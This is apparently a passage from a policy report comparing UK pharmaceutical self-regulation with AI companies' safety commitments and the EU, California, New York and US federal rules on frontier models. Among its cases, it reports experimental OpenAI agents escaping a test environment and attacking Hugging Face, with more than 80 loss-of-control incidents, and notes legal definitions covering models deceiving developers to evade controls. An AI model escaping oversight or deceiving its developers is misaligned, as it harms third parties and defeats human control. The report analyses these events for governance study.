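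Scanning would not reveal what a sales representative says in a consulting room or why a company chose its guests for a meeting. The chance of catching such conduct will probably stay close to the figure in the top row of the table. Deterring it then requires penalties in the millions or much stronger incentives for insiders to report it. Of the systems compared here, only the American one has tried both.

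## What AI companies have promised and what stands behind it

The AI industry has no equivalent of the PMCPA. When companies began publishing safety promises in 2023, no outside body was responsible for hearing complaints or ruling on breaches. The European Union, California and New York have since passed laws that cover some of what the companies promised. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models, but it did not rely on any safety code to do so.

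### Promises with no enforcer

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more, including IBM and Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to have staff and outsiders test new models for dangers, such as whether a model could help with biological weapons or hacking. They also promised to share information about risks with each other and with governments, protect unreleased models from theft, and publish what their models can and can't do. The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any already released.

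The commitments didn't provide for a monitor, a complaints process or a penalty. Some are so loosely worded that a breach would be hard to prove. For example, a company that promises to invest in security has arguably kept its word if it spends anything. Consumer protection law may apply if a company deceives customers with a promise it doesn't keep, but the case would be about the deception, not whether the model was safe.

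The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are more specific. Sixteen companies signed them in May 2024 at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments, and a few others joined later. The signatories included most of the leading American companies as well as Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risk became intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds.

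On paper, that is a bigger sacrifice than the ABPI Code requires, which restricts how a company promotes a medicine but not whether it can sell it. But each AI company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether its model has crossed them. The signatories agreed to explain how governments, academics and other outsiders are involved in assessing risks, but gave none of them the power to overrule a company. A company that missed the February 2025 deadline risked only bad publicity.

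Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. About a dozen companies had frameworks by the end of 2025.

Each company judges whether it has followed its own framework. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal safety advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. The equivalent in the drug industry would be a compliance department that ruled on its own company's leaflets and a managing director who could overrule it.

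OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided it announced the change. A reasonable argument for this is that one company's restraint may achieve little if a rival releases an equally dangerous model anyway. But it also means the least careful company can lead the others to loosen their promises. A drug company can't defend a misleading leaflet to the PMCPA by pointing out that a rival's leaflet is just as bad.

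The industry does have an association, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes technical reports on how to test models and write safety frameworks, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Companies may learn from each other this way, as chemical companies seem to have done about accidents. But the Forum doesn't hear complaints or punish members, so it is much more like a research group than like the ABPI.

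### The EU's code of practice

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but it describes one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, researchers and campaign groups. AI companies can't vote to amend it, unlike ABPI members, who can vote to amend their own code.

The Code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models, and one on safety and security for the most capable ones. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to:

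- write a safety framework and send it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules
- assess at least four dangers, namely chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation
- go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable
- send the AI Office a report on each model, usually after evaluation by independent outsiders
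- report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

Refusing to sign doesn't exempt Meta from the Act. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects companies either to sign or to comply with the Code's three chapters in some other way. A company that left the Code would therefore keep the same enforcer and have to show in some other way that it was obeying the law. That makes leaving less attractive than it is for a British drug company, which can exchange the PMCPA for the MHRA, a regulator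 that rarely uses its formal powers.

The Commission couldn't punish anyone under these rules until 2 August 2026. Since then it has had the power to evaluate models, restrict access to the EU market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The €15 million maximum therefore applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the company's commitments in the Code.

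The AI Office has also opened three routes for complaints. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, describes one for the public, one for businesses that build products on someone else's model, and one for whistleblowers who work with an AI company. The British drug system also depends heavily on outsiders and employees to report problems.

The Commission has only begun to use its powers. On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for the developers of the most capable models. By late November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced, how these affected the EU, and what they had changed in response (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). No fine or market restriction had been made public by early December.

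In one of the incidents, in July, two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. The Code requires signatories to report serious incidents to the AI Office, so his complaint suggests that the Office can't yet count on hearing about them first.

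*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect. In 2004 only four MHRA staff worked mainly on drug advertising, so 36 isn't tiny by the standards of medicines regulation, but checking a frontier model is much harder than reading an advertisement. In November, three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about test results and computing power and, if necessary, to go beyond questions to evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

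### California makes companies keep their own promises

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. Its strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers", meaning companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must write, publish and comply with a safety framework.

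The framework has to cover ten topics, including how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors and protects its models from theft. When it releases a model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of what it did to follow the framework. False or misleading statements about compliance are illegal unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

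If a company breaks its own framework, California's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Late amendments to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. No penalty under the law was publicly known by early December 2026.

The law gives outsiders some information but withholds much of what they would need to judge a company. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All these reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly report that doesn't name companies. The PMCPA considers publicity its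 main sanction, but California has largely given up that sanction for incidents.

The law's definition of an incident is also narrow. Most kinds count only if they cause death, injury or a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A model's deception of its developer to get around safety controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face could therefore fall outside the definition if nobody was hurt.

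Employees who report dangers have legal protection, which matters because insiders exposed much of the worst misconduct in the drug industry. The late amendments removed that protection for contractors, so a contractor who tests a company's models may risk more by speaking up than an employee would.

### New York adds a supervisor

New York's RAISE Act is similar, but nobody can enforce it until it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the final version requires large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" frameworks for their models.

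New York's RAISE Act requires companies to report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with the usual 15 days in California. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*). It is the only one of these AI laws with a fixed higher maximum for repeat offenders, in line with responsive regulation. But members of the public can't sue under the Act, and lawmakers dropped a requirement for outside audits from the final version (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

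New York has also created an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The department can write further rules as well as enforce existing ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers will have to file a disclosure naming their owners and contacts, renew it every two years and help pay for the office. The bill-tracking site PolicyRisk puts the fine for a missing or false disclosure at $1,000 a day. A company that depends on selling in New York can't avoid this supervision by leaving an association.

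The federal government may weaken both state laws. In December 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that got in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to the same law firm's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In June 2026 members of Congress from both parties circulated a draft bill that would temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Justice Department has also joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law, although that law concerns algorithmic discrimination, not catastrophic risks.

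### What the maximum fines could deter

As an invented example, suppose an AI company has annual revenue of $10 billion and its framework includes a month-long safety test. Skipping the test would let the company release a model early and make an extra $100 million.

California's maximum penalty of $1 million is 1% of that gain, so it wouldn't deter a company that cared only about profit, even one certain to get caught. The state would have to prove more than 100 separate violations to make the decision unprofitable. The $1 million is 0.01% of the company's revenue, close to the share of sales that British drug companies paid the PMCPA in 2025.

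The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $300 million. In Becker's model, the company would do better to run the test if it thought the chance of a maximum fine was above one in three. The Commission could also restrict the model's sale, which would reduce the profit from releasing it early. But the Commission has not yet fined anyone under these rules, and a first fine might be far below the maximum.

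These figures leave out damage to reputation, as did the earlier ones for the PMCPA's charges. A Californian lawsuit against a leading AI company would attract much more attention than a PMCPA ruling on a leaflet, and it might worry customers and investors more than the penalty would.

### The US government's access to new models

No US federal law makes AI companies keep their safety promises, but in 2026 the government took a large role in deciding when the most capable models are released. Its earlier testing was voluntary. According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had run pre-release tests with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, and with other companies from May 2026.

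On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to select. The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing of AI models.

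Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department used export controls, which normally restrict what companies can sell or send abroad. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut the models down for everyone.

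According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order to suspend access didn't explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique uncovered a few minor, already known software flaws, and it thought other public models could find them too. Before the launch, it had spent weeks testing the safeguards with the US government and others. This is the account of a company defending its product, and the government may have known more than it told Anthropic.

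The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Anthropic restored access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

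On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI said it didn't think such a process should become "the long-term default", according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026). The government approved a broad launch on 8 July.

#### Is this a licensing system?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration has in effect created a licensing system. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he points out that OpenAI agreed to the government's request two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. He thinks the order against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but distrusts the administration because it was already in a legal fight with the company over military contracts. A commentator for the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, which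 published *What Should Be Done* (2026), reached the same conclusion about licensing in June.

Others read the executive order more literally. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, interpreted it as ruling out licensing while creating the tests that a mandatory system would need. A legal analysis in Just Security argued that the government couldn't lawfully require permits without a statute, and that the courts would soon stop it if it tried. For a few weeks, though, the Commerce Department got much the same result through export controls.

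Conner's description fits what happened to the two companies in June and July. It is harder to say whether it still applies, because the government hasn't published the voluntary framework it finished in August. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covers and who has seen it. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents in September, and the two sides reached an agreement. Despite the agreement, the White House then refused to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

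These events show that the US government will act against an AI company, whereas few drug companies have had reason to expect the same of the MHRA. By Anthropic's account, the order took a product away from hundreds of millions of people for almost three weeks. That probably cost the company far more than any penalty under the California or New York laws would.

But the government didn't accuse Anthropic of breaking its safety framework, and Anthropic's cooperation in testing Fable before launch didn't protect the company. An AI company could reasonably conclude that it needs to stay on good terms with the administration, which isn't the same as keeping its published promises. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

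### How the AI rules compare with the PMCPA

The table leaves out the federal framework because its terms are secret.

| | PMCPA | White House and Seoul commitments, company frameworks | EU Code and AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints route | Anyone, including anonymously | None outside the company | Public, business customers and whistleblowers, to the AI Office | Public can report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services; protected reports by employees | Companies must report incidents; no private lawsuits |
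| Adjudicator | Panel, then Appeal Board | The company itself | European Commission, subject to the EU courts | Courts, if the Attorney General sues | Courts, if the Attorney General sues; Department of Financial Services for disclosures |
| Published rulings | A report naming the company after each complaint case | None | None so far | None so far; incident summaries won't name companies | Not yet in force |
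| Audit | By PMCPA staff, usually after serious breaches | Only if the company arranges it | Commission can evaluate models; Code usually calls for outside evaluation | None required, but companies must describe their use of outside assessors | None required |
| Penalties | £5,000 to £14,000 per matter, publicity, suspension or expulsion from the ABPI | None | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million; market restrictions | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day over disclosures |
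| Effect of leaving | MHRA takes over complaints; company can still sell | None | Company must show that it complies with the Act another way | Can't opt out, but can rewrite its framework | Can't opt out while operating in the state |
| State backstop | MHRA and criminal law | None specific to the promises | The Commission is the enforcer | The Attorney General is the enforcer | The Attorney General and the department are the enforcers |

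The PMCPA has a stronger record of published rulings than any of the AI arrangements. No AI company has yet faced a public ruling on whether it kept to its safety framework. The AI laws are stronger than the PMCPA on penalties and on stopping companies from leaving, although only the EU's fines are large compared with a leading AI company's revenue.

### Whose standard the laws enforce

SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require companies to keep promises they wrote themselves. Both laws also set some rules of their own, such as deadlines for reporting incidents, but neither sets a level of risk at which a company must hold back a model.

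Californian law holds AI companies to their own safety promises, which can penalise the company that promises most. Suppose one company promises to get an outside review before releasing any model that scores above 20% on a test of bioweapons knowledge, while another promises only "appropriate safeguards". Both then release models that score 30%, without a review. The first company has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, although their models are equally dangerous. The first company therefore has a legal reason to make its next framework vaguer.

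The first company could also raise its threshold to 40% before the release. Under SB 53 it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, which might be embarrassing, but it wouldn't need anyone's permission.

There is still a good argument for this approach. AI companies know more about their models than any legislature does, and thresholds written into law could be out of date within months. California's lawmakers also noted in SB 53 that the major companies had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but that their reporting was inconsistent and insufficient. The law at least bars a company from advertising a strict framework and then quietly ignoring it.

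Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a similar system, which they called enforced self-regulation, but theirs requires the state to approve each company's rules. California does not require that approval. New York's Department of Financial Services could move closer to it by writing detailed rules about what frameworks must contain.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, whether or not they have promised to. Companies that sign the Code still choose their own thresholds, but they have to justify them to the AI Office, and the Commission can order changes if it thinks the risks are too high. The Commission could object to both companies in the example if it had enough expertise to recognise the same danger behind the vaguer framework.

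British medicines law sets its own standard, so a misleading leaflet is illegal whatever the company has promised. The ABPI Code applies the same stricter rules to every company that has accepted it, so a company can't get an easier ruling from the PMCPA by promising less than its rivals.

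## How far AI companies have kept their promises

Nobody adjudicates whether AI companies keep their safety promises. The evidence comes instead from researchers, who have scored companies on what they publish, and from campaigners, politicians and, since November 2026, California's Attorney General, who have accused particular companies of breaking their promises.

### What companies can show for their White House promises

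Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, assessed all 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for the answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30, and Apple lowest, with four, though Apple had signed about a year after the others.

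The table shows how many of the 16 companies earned a point on some of the questions.

| What the company had to show | Companies |
|---|---|
| It reports what its models can do | 16 |
| It reports what its models shouldn't be used for | 15 |
| It shares safety information with other companies | 9 |
| It shares non-public safety information with government | 2 |
| Its testing covers every danger named in the commitment | 2 |
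| It has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| It helps citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to run a copy. Eleven companies scored zero on all three questions about this, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but that doesn't fit its scores for individual companies.)

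Wang and colleagues gave a company a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised. They ignored leaks and press reports. But apart from promising to report on their models, the companies had never agreed to publish proof, and a company that protected its model weights very well might have good reason not to describe how. This scoring put the burden of proof on the company, whereas at the PMCPA the complainant has to prove a breach. A zero therefore means only that the company hasn't publicly shown that it kept the promise.

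The 53% average could be too low, but it could also be too high, because some points were too easy to earn. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, in many cases because they don't make models that produce any. Without that commitment, the average falls to about 47%. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting abuse material there.

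Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers. They settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Two careful readers of the same documents disagreed on about a quarter of the answers, which is a sign of how vague the promises were.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The Forum's technical reports may have helped its members, but the members include most of the largest developers, which would probably have published more anyway. The table also fits the evidence from the chemical industry that codes work best when they call for things companies already want to do. Every company described what its models can do, for example, which is good advertising.

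### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, had seven reviewers grade nine companies on 37 indicators for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Six of the reviewers were academics, and the seventh runs a campaign group. They used public documents and the companies' survey answers, up to 3 June 2026.

Anthropic came first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with a C+ and a score of 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. On safety frameworks alone, the best grade was a B- and two companies got an F.

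These grades measure how well each company met the reviewers' own views of adequate safety, not whether it kept its promises. The reviewers also chose their own weights. A company that had promised nothing would still do badly. The institute's summary of its method lists no fixed penalty for silence. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

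The reviewers observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a dangerous level. They called this a "moving goalpost".

### When is a promise broken?

Suppose an AI company promises that outsiders will test each new model for a month before release. If it releases a model after one week of testing, it has broken its promise. But if it first changes its policy to require only a week, the release complies with the policy. And if it had promised only "appropriate testing", it could say that a week was appropriate.

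In each case, the public gets a model that was tested for one week, but the company has broken its promise only in the first. Drug companies have less room to weaken a commitment without breaking it. A single company can't rewrite the ABPI Code the week before a campaign, and the PMCPA's Panel, not the company, decides what a vague clause means.

### Late and missing documents

Missed deadlines are the easiest breaches to recognise. The Seoul signatories' safety frameworks were due by February 2025, but xAI had only a draft by then. It said it would finish the framework within three months, missed that deadline too, and published it in August.

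Other signatories took longer still. In June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework from Z.ai, the Chinese company that had signed as Zhipu, and was still urging Mistral to publish a full one. Mistral has also signed the EU Code, which requires a framework, but it can send this to the AI Office without publishing it. Neither company faced a penalty. The institute's index gave Z.ai a passing grade overall but failed xAI, which did eventually publish a framework.

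Google's case is less clear. In 2023 it promised the White House that it would report publicly on its significant new models, including how it had tested their safety. On 25 March 2025 it let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, but it didn't publish a safety report until mid-April. Google said the March release was experimental. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them, and the dispute ended there.

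The public could already use the model, and calling it experimental didn't make it any safer. Google's explanation isn't absurd, since companies do need to test unfinished products. But if a company can postpone its report by labelling the release differently, the promise doesn't restrain it much.

### OpenAI's safeguards for a high-risk model

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires special safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. If so, OpenAI had probably broken California's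 SB 53, which requires companies to follow their own frameworks and had been in force for five weeks.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for high-risk models that can also work by themselves for long periods, which it calls long-range autonomy. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, but said it had no definitive test for this and relied on indirect ones.

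Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the campaign group Encode, had read the documents and didn't think they were ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if they were, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

The timing counts against OpenAI. SB 53 lets companies revise their frameworks, so OpenAI could easily have fixed the wording before announcing the model. Instead it announced the more lenient reading along with the model that benefited from it. This doesn't prove a breach, because OpenAI may have meant this all along, but it shows how a company can defend itself by pointing to its own poor drafting.

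The Attorney General's office told Nolan it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. By early December 2026, no penalty had followed, and the office hadn't publicly cleared OpenAI.

### The Hugging Face break-in

A different incident led to the first lawsuit by a state over an AI company's control of its own models. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

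SB 53 turned out to be little use. California said the attack didn't meet the law's threshold for reporting an incident (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while failing to follow its own internal policies. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had already escaped. The title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public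 nuisance, not SB 53.

OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also said that it had published detailed reports on the attack, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. OpenAI may be right to object to being the only company sued, but that objection doesn't address the charge that it misled people about its own controls.

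Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each per defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted a violation for every customer OpenAI had misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profit from the practices and change how it works, which would probably cost it more than the penalties.

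The case may produce the first court ruling on what an AI company told the public about its safety practices. The claims are still only allegations, and Bonta has a strong incentive to describe OpenAI's conduct as unfavorably as possible.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into levels by how dangerous they could be and set safeguards for each level. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the main promise as a commitment to pause developing and deploying models if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level.

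Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). The company had expected the industry to agree on the risks by then, but the industry had not. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reported. The new version includes a safety roadmap, published risk reports and a process for outsiders to review those reports.

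There is no public evidence that a model had reached the point at which Anthropic would have had to pause, so the company seems to have rewritten its promise before it could break it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The post concedes that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself.

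Anthropic's reasoning deserves to be taken seriously. One careful company can't make an industry safe, and if it stops while its rivals carry on, it may lose its influence over them. Announcing a change is also more honest than keeping a promise on paper and ignoring it. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. A promise to pause matters most when a company has the most to lose by pausing, and that is mainly because its rivals won't stop. If the company gives up the promise for that reason, the promise probably never offered much protection.

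The policy has also been changing much more often. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons for most of the recent versions, but its list has none for version 3.0, which dropped the pause.

Some earlier changes attracted less attention. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the safeguards for its fourth level, ASL-4, by the time its models reached the third, ASL-3. When Claude Opus 4 became its first model to need ASL-3 protections, in May 2025, critics complained that the company had dropped this promise from later versions of its safety policy. Eight days before releasing that model, Anthropic had also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by some employees with access to the relevant systems. It may have had good technical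 reasons, since insiders are very hard to stop.

#### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". They conclude that the company "is not a safe AI company". According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow.

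The word "quietly" is unfair to the February change, which Anthropic announced and explained in a blog post, but it better describes what happened to the ASL-4 promise. The signatories also don't share a view of what Anthropic should do instead. They include Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development, and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded a rival company, xAI. Max Tegmark signed too, although the institute he chairs had ranked Anthropic first for safety four months earlier. That ranking only compared nine companies with each other, so it doesn't imply that Anthropic is safe.

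Anthropic had already given its main answer in February, when it argued that pausing alone wouldn't make the world safer. That explains why it changed the pledge, but doesn't address the signatories' complaint that the company still benefits from the reputation the old pledge helped to build.

Despite the statement, Anthropic's share sale was the largest on record, raising more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. The company might have raised more if it had kept its promise to pause, or less, because investors could have feared that it would one day stop selling its best product. Dropping the pledge didn't stop Anthropic from raising money, much as Astellas's suspension didn't visibly hurt its share price.

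### Promises that did restrict a release

Safety frameworks have sometimes changed what companies did. When Anthropic's tests suggested that Claude Opus 4 might help a novice build a biological weapon, the company couldn't rule out that the model had reached the ASL-3 threshold in its framework. As a precaution, it released the model with the stricter ASL-3 protections, including software that blocks dangerous answers about such weapons and tighter security for the model's weights. Even after narrowing the security standard, Anthropic took on work and expense that a company without a framework could have avoided.

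OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes treating the model as high-risk for biology and releasing it with the same safeguards as other models in the GPT-5 family. So OpenAI's framework did restrict the model that led to the first SB 53 dispute.

A release clearly delayed by a safety framework is harder to find. In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed the company's first open-weight language model in years for more safety tests. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and nobody can recall it once people have copied it. OpenAI then tried to retrain the model for biological and cyber attacks, to see how dangerous someone else could make it. It concluded that the model stayed below its framework's "high" threshold, and released it in August. Altman didn't say that the framework had forced the delay, and the company may have had other reasons, but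 the extra tests covered dangers that the framework names.

These cases are evidence that the frameworks are more than public relations. They also show the frameworks' limits, because each company still released its model, with some extra safeguards or after a few weeks. None of the companies' own promises has visibly restricted them as much as the US government did in June 2026, when it made Anthropic withdraw two models and had OpenAI limit the launch of GPT-5.6.

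A framework's failures are also easier to see than its successes. A company that cancels a dangerous project early because the model would breach its framework may never tell anyone.

### Why nobody can calculate a breach rate

The PMCPA decided 119 cases from 2024 and found a breach in 58% of them. That figure is imperfect, but it exists because the PMCPA ruled on each case. Disputes about AI companies' promises usually stop at the point where an adjudicator would have to decide whether a promise was broken.

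| Dispute | What an adjudicator would have to decide | Who has decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks missing after the Seoul deadline | Does a draft count, or a framework that only a regulator can read? | Nobody |
| Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Is an "experimental" release a release? | Nobody |
| OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex | Did the framework require the safeguards for a model without long-range autonomy? | Nobody publicly |
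| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Did OpenAI mislead people about how it controlled its tests? | A court, if the case gets that far |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | May a company withdraw a promise before it has to act on it? | Nobody |

Depending on the answers, the breach rate across these five disputes could range from 0% to 100%. Even if everyone agreed on the answers, the rate would cover only the disputes that outsiders happened to notice.

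The scorecards don't give a breach rate comparable to the PMCPA's. Companies scored an average of 53% on their White House promises, but that doesn't mean they broke the other 47%, because most of the lost marks could reflect a lack of disclosure. The PMCPA also measures breaches by case, and counts a case as a breach if the company loses on a single allegation. By that standard all 16 companies failed, since none got full marks.

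Incident counts are also weak evidence of whether companies have kept their promises. OpenAI's 80 losses of control can't be converted into a rate without the total number of tests, and an escape doesn't necessarily break a promise. A company might have promised to monitor its agents closely without promising that none would ever escape.

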